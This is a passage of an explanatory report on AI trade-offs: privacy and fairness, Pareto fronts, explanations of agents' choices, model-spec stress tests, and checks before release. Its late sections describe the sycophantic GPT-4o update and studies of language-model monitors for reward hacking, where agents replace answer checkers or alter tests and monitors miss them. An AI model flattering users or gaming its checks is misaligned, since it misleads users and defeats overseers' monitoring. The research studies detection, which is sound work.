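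Demelius and colleagues tested an earlier claim that private training need not harm fairness if developers tune settings such as the learning rate for the private model, instead of reusing settings that suit an ordinary model. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six data sets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but there was only one on which it removed a disparity that privacy had added. Tuning is therefore worth trying but unreliable, and the researchers note that it can itself leak private information.

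Starting from a model already trained on public data seems to help more. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 14 million public images, then used DP-SGD to finetune it on chest X-rays. On one set of X-rays, its AUC was 89.2% at an ε of 8, compared with 90.0% for the same network finetuned without privacy. With much stronger privacy, at an ε of 1, its AUC was 86.3%. On a second set, the gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger in the private model.

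The amount of data also matters. Berrada and colleagues give the approximation

ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

where B is the number of examples per step, T the number of steps, σ the noise and N the number of people. With twice as many people and everything else unchanged, ε is about half as large. A hospital with few patients therefore has to accept more noise than a large one for the same privacy, and probably a larger loss of accuracy.

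*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) derives a limit on how much privacy can worsen fairness. The limit is tighter if the model trained without privacy protection is confident about each group, because a small disturbance to the model is more likely to change a prediction that was nearly a tie.

There is less evidence for language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start is still less useful than non-private models. The paper also warns that applying differential privacy only during finetuning leaves the original training data exposed. That exposure matters less for the X-ray network, because the images it first learned from were public.

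Privacy may even reduce some biases. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared the private model VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size. On a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped sentence 50.3% of the time and the ordinary model 58.8%, where 50% is neutral. But the improvement did not reliably carry over to text the models wrote. In one test, VaultGemma's passages about men and women differed more in tone than the ordinary model's. Since only one private model was available and the ordinary model came from a newer family, privacy may not explain all the differences.

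### When fairness costs almost nothing

Adding a requirement can never improve the best achievable score on the original objective, because it only removes models from the choice. If H is the set of all available models, H_C the set of those that meet the requirement, and L the error that training minimises, then

min over H_C of L(h) ≥ min over H of L(h)

Adding a requirement doesn't lower the best achievable performance if one of the best models already meets it. Rudin's argument that readable models can match black boxes relies on the same possibility. How often this happens with fairness requirements is an empirical question.

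*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four settings where a programme could handle only a limited number of cases. A county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students likely to drop out. The fourth setting, based on public data, was a hypothetical programme to help teachers whose crowdfunding requests might fail.

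The researchers measured accuracy by precision (also called PPV), the share of selected cases that turned out to need help. They judged fairness by whether groups had equal recall, the share of cases needing help that the programme selected. In the unadjusted models, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between students who were old for their grade and the rest reached 250%.

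To correct this, the researchers gave each group its own cut-off score while keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the cut-offs using data from one period and tested them on a later one. Recall became much more equal, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). This doesn't rule out a loss of precision, but an average loss of under one point is small in practical terms.

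An invented example shows how the loss of precision can be so small. Suppose the Kansas programme replaces 20 of its 500 people, all just above the cut-off, with 20 from another group just below it. If half of each set need help, the programme loses ten correct choices and gains ten. If only 40% of the new people need help, it gains eight, and precision falls by 0.4 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy could be greater in programmes with more places, where the adjustment may require larger changes, or where the data predict need much less well for one group. They also equalised only recall, which means equal false negative rates. By Chouldechova's formula, if base rates differ and some selections are wrong, precision and false positive rates cannot both be equal as well. The programme in Kansas could therefore improve one kind of fairness with almost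 no loss of accuracy and still be unable to satisfy every kind.

### Conflicts that come from the measure

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a trade-off between two metrics is not necessarily a conflict between the values they represent. Fazelpour criticises an approach in which technical experts find the Pareto front and other people choose the point on it that they prefer. This approach assumes that the metrics measure what people care about, that the model's score determines the quality of the final decision, and that present results are a good guide to later ones.

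The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a good test of the first assumption. Their model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs. The patients it selected accounted for less of the total costs but more of the illness. If the goal was to find sick patients, accuracy and fairness therefore improved together. The model appears to trade accuracy for fairness when accuracy is measured by costs.

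Even with a better measure, the hospital still had to choose between two goals. It also wanted to prevent avoidable costs, and the model trained to predict those costs captured more of them but less of the illness. Fazelpour accepts that looking beyond the model often reveals new conflicts between values.

In criminal justice, a better measure may not exist. Chouldechova notes that her data include only officially recorded reoffending, and she cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch people in one group more often, the true base rates may be closer together or further apart than 51% and 39%. Part of the conflict between fairness measures could then come from the records, but nobody can retrain the tool on unsolved crimes.

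Fazelpour's second point is that a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions when a person uses it. Suppose one model gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and the doctor misses all 10 errors. Another gets 15 wrong, but the doctor recognises and corrects every one. If she follows the model in all other cases, she makes 10 mistakes with the first and none with the second. The benefit depends on the doctor noticing the errors, which people often fail to do. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who used biased models did little better when they also saw explanations. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model in the hope of better teamwork should therefore test the doctors and the model together.

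Results can also improve or worsen over time, and Fazelpour gives examples of both. A company that hires for diversity may accept a short-term loss and later gain from a team that solves problems better. A lender that approves more loans to a disadvantaged group may appear fairer at first, but if many borrowers cannot repay, their credit records suffer and the gap between groups can widen. A test on past data would not show either outcome.

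These examples support Fazelpour's claim that a trade-off between metrics need not be a conflict between values, though they don't show how often such conflicts disappear. Chouldechova's formula still holds, but how much a particular inequality matters can depend on the setting. In Kansas, a false positive means that someone is offered help they may not have needed. In sentencing, the conflict is about values as well as metrics. A false positive there could mean more time in prison, but if the designers equalise false positive rates, a high-risk rating may no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this gives a judge a reason to treat people differently by group.

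### Measuring the conflict in a particular system

An inspector can learn little about a particular system from the general claim that fairness or privacy reduces accuracy. Private training lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on a rare digit, but lowered AUC by less than one point on a set of chest X-rays. For a risk score, the inspector can use each group's base rate and Chouldechova's formula to calculate how far apart the groups' error rates must be at a given PPV. If the actual gap is much larger, base rates alone do not explain it.

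When developers say that a requirement would hurt the model's performance too much, she can ask them to train the model with and without it and report the results for each group. They should try several settings and more than one metric, since Demelius and colleagues found that both can change the conclusion. She should also check the results against another plausible measure of the goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness and cost. If people will make the final decisions, the test should include them. The results may change when the population or the number of places changes, so the developers will need to repeat the test.

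## How trade-offs are made visible

Comparing a model trained with a requirement to one trained without it can reveal a conflict, but people who want to choose a compromise also need to see the other options. If a system has already selected one, they need to know what was lost as a result.

### Producing the options

A team that wants to plot a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, first has to produce the options. The direct way is to train many models, each with different weights on the goals, and test them all. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) describes an alternative, training one network on many randomly chosen weights, which it receives as an extra input. Afterwards, a user can change the weights and get different behaviour without retraining.

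Both approaches usually rely on weighted sums, which cannot select compromises in concave parts of the front. A gap in the plot may therefore mean only that the training method missed a compromise.

Researchers often use hypervolume to measure how well a set of options covers the front. With two goals scored from zero, each option covers the rectangle between itself and the origin, and the hypervolume is the total area covered. Options at (4, 1) and (1, 4) cover an area of 7. Adding a compromise at (3, 3) raises the area to 11.

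Park and Sung note that most benchmarks have only two to four goals, whereas a jet engine's control system may have to balance eight. The number of weightings to cover grows quickly as goals are added. If weights are set in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two goals, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

One approach is to merge correlated goals before the agent learns from them. If each merged goal is a sum of all the original goals with positive weights, the best policy for any weighting of the merged goals is also on the Pareto front of the original goals. This approach has been tested with up to sixteen goals. But each merged goal fixes the relative weights of the goals inside it, so a plot of merged goals hides some of the trade-offs people wanted to see.

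### Reading a plot of two goals

On a plot with one goal on each axis, the slope between two options on the front is the amount of one goal given up for each unit gained of the other. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues used hospital data to train one model on avoidable costs and another on chronic conditions. Switching from the first to the second gains 1.8 percentage points of illness and loses 3.3 points of avoidable costs, or about 1.8 points of avoidable costs for each point of illness. A hospital that thinks a point of illness is worth more than that should switch.

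If the front is a smooth curve, the price changes along it. A weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ normally selects the point where

−df₂/df₁ = w₁/w₂

At the chosen model, the amount of one objective lost per unit gained in another along the Pareto front equals the ratio set by the developer's weights on those objectives. So if a developer publishes the front and marks the model it chose, readers can estimate the weights even if the developer has kept them private.

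The main weakness of these displays is that they include only the goals someone has named, and only as they were measured. For example, the hospital model trained on total costs is not on this front, because the avoidable-cost model captured more of both avoidable costs and illness. If the hospital adds total costs as a third goal, the total-cost model joins the front, because it captured more of those costs than either of the others. The two-goal plot also leaves out race, although the two models on its front selected different shares of Black patients.

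A display also shows only the models someone has trained. A line drawn between the two hospital models would suggest that intermediate options exist, but a model trained on a mixture of their labels could fall above or below that line.

### More goals than a plot has axes

With three goals the front is a surface, and with more than three nobody can draw it directly. A common substitute is a parallel coordinates plot, which gives each goal its own vertical axis and draws each option as a line that meets every axis at the option's score. If higher is better on every axis, lines that cross between neighbouring axes indicate a trade-off, and roughly parallel lines mean the two goals rise together. Readers can easily compare only neighbouring axes, and with ten goals any order of the axes puts only nine of the 45 pairs side by side.

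Another substitute is a projection, a flat map on which options with similar scores appear close together. A projection can handle many goals, but its axes have no meaning of their own, and flattening the data distorts some of the distances between options.

*ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser tool for exploring the results of evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. The tool draws one map of the designs and another of their scores, with a parallel coordinates plot below. Selecting a solution in one view highlights it in the others.

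The demonstration uses three standard test problems. In one, an artificial problem, the algorithm tries to minimise ten goals. Two solutions that were each other's nearest neighbours had a lopsided trade-off, with one better on a single goal and the other better on the remaining nine. Another pair had similar scores but very different designs. In a real project, a person could choose between such designs on grounds the goals don't cover, such as ease of repair.

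The second problem concerns the front structure of a car and has three goals. Its Pareto front had about three clusters, and NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, found no solutions in one of them. Ma and colleagues could see this because the problem comes with reference points that approximate the true Pareto front. A team working on a new problem usually has no such reference points, so it couldn't tell from its plot that a whole region was missing.

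In the third problem, an electrical filter with ten goals, the map again seemed to have gaps. But the parallel coordinates plot showed nearby solutions with almost the same scores as the ones that seemed missing, so the gaps may come from the projection. The plot also showed that nine of the goals rose and fell together while the tenth partly conflicted with them, so a person choosing a filter could concentrate on one main trade-off.

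The evaluation of ParetoLens consists of these case studies, a speed test and interviews with six experts. The tool prepared up to 2,000 solutions in less than half a minute. The experts liked the linked views and asked for a way to compare several sets of solutions. Those who work on engineering applications worried that the display did not show what the solutions meant in practice. Two of the six had helped design the tool, and one of them is a co-author. The evaluation did not test whether people make better choices with the tool than with a table or a simple plot.

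### Explaining one decision

A front compares whole models or designs, but a person may want to know why a system took one particular action. Many reinforcement learning systems choose actions by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in situation s. A single estimate mixes all the goals together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate estimate for each type of reward:

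Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)

The system still takes the action with the highest total. In the invented example below, a delivery robot chooses between two corridors.

| Goal | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving soon | 40 | 32 | +8 |
| Saving battery | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Keeping the package level | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Avoiding collisions | −12 | −3 | −9 |
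| Keeping quiet | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 46 | 41 | +5 |

The totals show only that the robot rates the short corridor as slightly better, while the separate estimates show that it trades a higher risk of collisions for savings in time and battery.

Some systems have too many goals for a person to read the whole table. The reward in one version of the video game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The short corridor's disadvantages add up to 10. Its advantage in time, 8, is too small to outweigh them, but adding battery brings the total to 13. To show why both are needed, the explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the set if its smallest advantage were removed. Without battery, the advantage is 8, which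 the collision risk of 9 exceeds. The explanation therefore lists time, battery and collisions, and leaves out the other two goals.

These explanations are only as accurate as the separate estimates. An earlier method trained each estimate as if its own goal would decide every later action. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid game, the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate estimates showed why. The treasure estimate included the reward for collecting the treasure later, and the gold estimate included the reward for going to fetch some gold. Staying put therefore seemed to earn both rewards, although the agent collected neither.

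Their own method updates every estimate by assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the estimates become correct if the problem is small enough to store a value for every action in every situation. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid game the networks' estimates came very close to the true values.

The method requires a reward that already has meaningful parts, so it doesn't work on a reward model trained only on people's overall preferences.

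*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested such displays on 124 people without AI training. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for six types of expected reward, some saw saliency maps of what the agent was responding to, some saw both and some saw neither. They then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

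Participants who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but those who saw only the bars did not. When the researchers pooled the four groups, people who had seen bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012). One participant with both displays noticed that the agent's estimated value for its own destruction had become positive. As its health fell, it could survive only by attacking allies, which would bring a large penalty. The total score alone would not have shown why the estimate was positive.

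### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

A table for each action is impractical when a robot makes hundreds of moves on one route. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) explain the whole route by comparing it with rejected routes. Their robot delivers packages in a building, and its planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

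To explain a route, the software solves the planning problem again for each goal, with an added limit that requires that goal to improve. The relative weights of the other goals stay the same. The software then fills in a fixed template with what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and by how much. The template ends with a statement that the improvement is not worth the loss. If no route does better on a goal, the software reports that the chosen route is already the best available for it.

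In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the planner must treat one collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of travel. A user who would accept an extra collision to save 10 minutes can see that the robot's priorities differ from hers without seeing the weights.

The alternatives have to differ enough to be informative. If the software requires only a tiny improvement, it may find a nearly identical route. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let designers set a larger target and accept a route that falls slightly short of it.

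The researchers tested the explanations on people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the treatment group also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. After the researchers excluded 7 of the 106 people for invalid answers, 49 remained in the control group and 50 in the treatment group, each with three answers.

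The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds are different from probabilities, so this does not mean that a correct answer was 3.8 times more likely, as the paper also describes it. The following figures are probabilities for a typical participant and question, calculated from the fitted model's coefficients.

| Scenario | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
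|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best available | 68% | 89% |
| A better route existed | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people were slightly worse than chance at noticing that a better route existed. They were about as confident in those scenarios as when the robot was right. Explanations raised average confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

This is good evidence that showing alternatives can help people judge a choice. In the experiments on apartment prices, by contrast, participants who saw a model's calculation sometimes corrected its error less. This may be because an alternative gives people something to compare, while the calculation gave them more to work through. But the tasks also differed in many other ways.

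Participants in the robot study were also told exactly how much each goal was worth, which removed the hardest part of the task. Real users rarely know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision. The control group saw no alternative routes, so the study can't show whether the explanatory text added anything to a simple list of them.

### Tracing a trade-off to particular habits

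Some systems have no readable plan to compare. A robot that runs by sending signals to its joints may have learned habits that favour one goal over another, but nobody can read those habits from the signals. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for them by removing behaviours from the training data and measuring what changes. One of their tests uses a simulated running robot that has to balance speed against saving energy, with a network that takes the weights on the two goals as an input. The method has five steps:

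1. They fix the weights and record 25 runs of the trained robot, each up to 500 time steps long, with a random action 5% of the time.
2. They cut the recordings into slightly overlapping segments of 20 steps, and a network turns each segment into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar segments, such as short hops or long strides.
4. They train a smaller model to imitate the robot from all the segments, then train another for each group with that group left out.
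5. They compare how well these models do on each goal.

With speed and energy weighted equally, the algorithm found three groups. The table shows how results differed from those of the imitation trained on everything when the researchers left out each group.

| Group left out | Change in speed score | Change in energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | +34% | −15% |
| Group 1 | +24% | −6% |
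| Group 2 | −29% | +11% |

Leaving out group 0 made the robot faster and less economical, so those segments had been saving energy at the expense of speed. Recordings support this, because the robot takes smaller, slower hops in group 0 than in the others. (The paper's discussion section reverses the result and credits group 0 with speed.)

The researchers measure how far a group shifts the trade-off by subtracting the change in one goal from the change in the other. For group 0, the shift is 34 − (−15) = 49 percentage points. This helps separate habits that trade one goal for another from skills that serve both. For example, when the researchers left out a group of fast diagonal movements, a four-legged robot with equal weights on moving along two directions lost 14% on one and 13% on the other. The shift is only about 1 point, although the movements clearly mattered.

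The explanations describe the imitations, which may differ from the original robot. In the speed and energy test, the imitation trained on all the segments scored about 10% lower on speed than the robot it copied. Each result is a single figure with no error range, so a small change could be due to chance in training. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, leaving out any group changed either score by less than 5%, which reveals little about the robot's habits. Rajapakse and colleagues did not test whether people understand the robot better, or choose better weights, after seeing the results.

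### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

In the robot examples, designers named the goals and gave them weights. For a language model, the trade-off is often unstated. A developer may publish a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but it can require both helpfulness and caution without a rule for which takes priority in a given conversation. Researchers can write requests in which two values conflict and observe what the model does.

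Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write requests that made two values hard to satisfy together. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. For each pair, the models wrote one request and two more versions, each with the user leaning towards one of the values. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with giving the company sound advice.

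After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. They analysed a varied subset of about 300,000, using answers from twelve models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and each real answer received the score of the description it matched. The researchers measured disagreement as

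D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. They counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 6 on a value and the other six scored 3, for example, D would be at least 1.5. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Disagreement between different companies' models might only reflect different policies, so Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models trained to follow the same published specification. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with it. In the table, an answer fails if the majority judged it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

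| Scenarios | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In another comparison among the five OpenAI models, the share of scenarios where all five failed rose from 0.7% when they disagreed little to 9.7% when they disagreed a lot. Zhang and colleagues argue that this points to faults in the specification. When five models give very different answers, at least one should normally be acceptable, so if all fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. The researchers found such conflicts between the instruction to assume users have good intentions and the safety rules. When information has a legitimate use but could also cause harm, giving it may break the safety rules, while refusing may break the instruction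 to assume good intentions.

For some requests, the specification was also too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed all the answers, although some were clearly more useful.

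In other cases, the judges interpreted the rules differently. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one of the OpenAI models supplied it. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while another rejected it because it left out well-established science. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

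The judges' inconsistency weakens the numerical results. In scenarios where the models disagree strongly, all five fail 9.7% of the time if the majority of judges decides, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. Scenarios that divide models may also be harder, so all five could fail even under a clear specification. The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages because readers can check whether two rules conflict.

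Looking for disagreement between models also misses conflicts that every model resolves in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the refusals follow the specification's requirement of factual accuracy but break its rule about presenting any point of view on request.

The study also reveals priorities whose relative weights no developer had published. In the scenarios where the twelve models disagreed, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. A Claude model identified these values in the answers, so its interpretation may have affected the pattern. Models released since then may have different priorities.

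These results show which value a model favours in a given scenario, but not how much of the other value it would give up. To estimate that amount, researchers would need to keep the request the same and gradually raise the stakes for one value until the model changed its answer. For the cloud-computing request, they could vary how much money the company would lose if the promised savings never came.

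## From an explanation to a check

When an inspection finds a fault, someone still has to stop it from coming back. That usually means stating a requirement, writing a test for it, deciding who can block a release when the model fails the test, and watching for the same fault once the model is in use. An explanation helps mostly at the start, before anyone has stated the requirement, and the later steps are verification.

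### One requirement, from a hunch to a launch rule

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a useful case because OpenAI described both its review process and the changes it planned. The first hint of the problem came when some expert testers felt uneasy about the model during what the company calls "vibe checks". They had no technical explanation for the model's answers, but their unease could have led the company to the fault, which its written tests did not cover.

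The Model Spec already stated the goal, but OpenAI had no test of whether a model met it. It then promised to add one. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process.

"Don't be sycophantic" is too vague to test, so someone has to choose a narrower requirement. One invented version is that the assistant's verdict on a business plan must not depend on what the user hopes to hear. A tester writes pairs of prompts with the same plan, where the user hopes for a yes in one and a no in the other, and calculates

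flip rate = pairs in which the verdict changes / all pairs

If the tester runs 300 pairs and sees no flips, the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). In its first post on the update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked one such question a week, a 1% flip rate would still mean five million unreliable verdicts a week.

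Whoever writes the test must also decide what counts as sycophancy. The flip rate doesn't measure tone, so an assistant could praise every plan extravagantly before rejecting it and still pass. Some users may want gentler criticism than others, and OpenAI conceded in the same post that no single default can suit everyone.

The test protects users only if failing it has consequences. Before the April update, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was also extending its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. OpenAI later promised to block launches over such faults, including problems with the model's personality, and said it could base these decisions on proxy measurements or testers' impressions. A person with a hunch can therefore stop a release before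 anyone has written the right test. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch.

### What proofs, tests and monitoring establish

Developers can sometimes build a model so that a property must hold. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of a credit score that can never fall when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same:

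if income′ ≥ income, then score(income′, z) ≥ score(income, z)

z stands for all the other inputs. A proof of this property covers every possible applicant, including ones no tester would think of, and doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the model. But it covers only the property as stated. A person who changes jobs to earn more also has a shorter record with her employer, so her score may still fall. Kim and Doshi-Velez add that many guarantees no longer hold when their assumptions fail, for example when new data no longer resemble the old, and that requiring a guarantee can make predictions worse.

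A similar guarantee is possible for the business plans. The developer could have a separate copy of the model judge each plan without seeing the user's message, then require the assistant to report that verdict. The verdict could not depend on the user's hopes unless the plan itself revealed them. The assistant could still flatter the user in the rest of its answer.

Tests before release are more flexible because they can measure anything that someone can score, such as a self-driving car's near misses over a series of runs. They give an error rate for the situations tested, and people have to judge how far it applies elsewhere. Monitoring covers real use. According to Kim and Doshi-Velez, it can pick up small errors that accumulate over many decisions, and a change in the error rate can indicate that the incoming data have changed. Monitoring also keeps working after minor updates without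 a new review. However, it finds faults only after they have reached users, and it may not reveal the cause.

All these checks can turn into proxies. If developers train the assistant to lower its flip rate, it may learn to keep its verdict even after the user points out a real mistake, which would give it an excellent flip rate but make its advice worse. Monitoring has the same weakness if it tracks users' approval, which an assistant can raise through flattery. Even a proof can mislead. The lender's guarantee about income will always hold, but if the lender presents it as evidence of fairness, customers may overlook that it does not rule out discrimination by race or sex.

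Developers can limit the damage by keeping some tests out of training and by writing new ones when users report faults that the old ones missed. OpenAI calls its prepared test questions a "proxy" for how useful a model is, and expects real use to keep revealing problems that its tests do not catch.

### How well monitors detect reward hacking

People cannot read every record of what an agent did on long coding tasks, so developers use other language models as monitors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public data sets on reward hacking and related behaviour, with 92,761 entries in a common format. The hacks range from filling a recommendation letter with superlatives, because the grader counts positive words, to replacing the function that checks an answer with one that passes every answer.

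The researchers tested six off-the-shelf models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six of the data sets. Each monitor read a task and a response, then gave the probability that the response was a hack. The researchers counted a probability of 50% or more as a flag. The AUC in the table measures how well a monitor ranks hacks above clean responses. The last column covers MALT, which is METR's collection of agent records, and TRACE, a set of simulated coding sessions. Both contain long tasks in which an agent uses software tools.

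| Monitor | AUC | Clean responses flagged | Accuracy on the other four sources | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, also had an AUC of 0.960, but it became unavailable before the researchers could finish testing it on MALT.

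The first four monitors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE contain long tool-use records, which a company would most want to monitor. Quan and colleagues caution that tool use may not be the cause, because these two sources differ from the others in several ways, including length, types of hack and how people labelled them.

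Even a detector with the better figures would produce many false alarms where hacking is rare. Assuming half the examples were hacks, roughly the balance the researchers aimed for, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught about 89% of them. If it performed equally well in a company where 100 of 10,000 records contain a hack, it would flag 89 hacks and about 218 clean records, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

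Small changes in set-up also affected the results. When Quan and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning from the records, the AUC of a small Qwen model rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but Qwen 3.5 Flash's fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of examples. When they gave Qwen 3.5 Flash only suspicious excerpts, its AUC was 0.958 if it had chosen the excerpts itself and 0.879 if GPT-5 Nano had chosen them.

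Training the small Qwen model as a monitor helped unevenly. The researchers trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Its average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. They also trained a version on multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.999 on new questions of that kind but 0.492 on written responses, where guessing would score 0.5. A company that tested its monitor only on data like its training data could therefore install one that did not work.

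### Comparing sessions with one another

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) present TRACE in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions covering 54 types of hack, and three software engineers reviewed the sessions. The final set has 517 sessions, including 249 clean ones. The researchers then asked six of the leading models as of January 2026 to find the hacks, giving them sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

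GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups. The paper's introduction describes the higher figure as the share of hacks found, but its definition is different. It is a macro F1 score, the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for clean ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For hacked sessions, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. Flagging the full set of 517 sessions by coin toss would give a macro F1 of about 50%. If the single-session test had a similar mix of hacked and clean sessions, the best model scored below that level. A monitor can score this low by missing most hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a clean session but found very few hacked ones. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten sessions together.

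*RH-Detect* reports more encouraging results on the same sessions. Even if Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made no mistakes on MALT, its combined accuracy means that it classified about 68% of the TRACE sessions correctly, one at a time. The two teams used different models, instructions and measures, any of which could explain the gap. It would be unwise to quote either result as the general ability of language models to detect hacking.

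Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the monitors' reasoning to see why they missed hacks. Some monitors excused a hack because the user in the session had accepted the result. Others trusted an agent that was open about taking a shortcut or treated a hack as merely poor engineering. The models were fairly good at naming mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, and much worse at naming those that depended on the purpose of the task.

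Comparing sessions seems to help a monitor recognise what is abnormal, and it helped more when most sessions in the group were clean. The researchers based their groups on a training method that generates several attempts at each task. In ordinary use, an agent often makes only one attempt, so the monitor may have nothing similar to compare it with.

### If performance can be tested, why explain?

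Some philosophers doubt that developers need explanations. London, for example, uses aspirin to argue that evidence of reliability can matter more than understanding. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that interpretability is a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination, and that people can often pursue those ends more directly.

This objection can be strong, as in the case of the cholesterol system, because a broad enough outcome includes the effects of causes that nobody listed. Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to treatment chosen by the system or by doctors, then count heart attacks and deaths over five years among everyone who received a prescription. If patients stopped taking the system's treatments and were harmed as a result, the count would include that harm even if nobody had thought about adherence.

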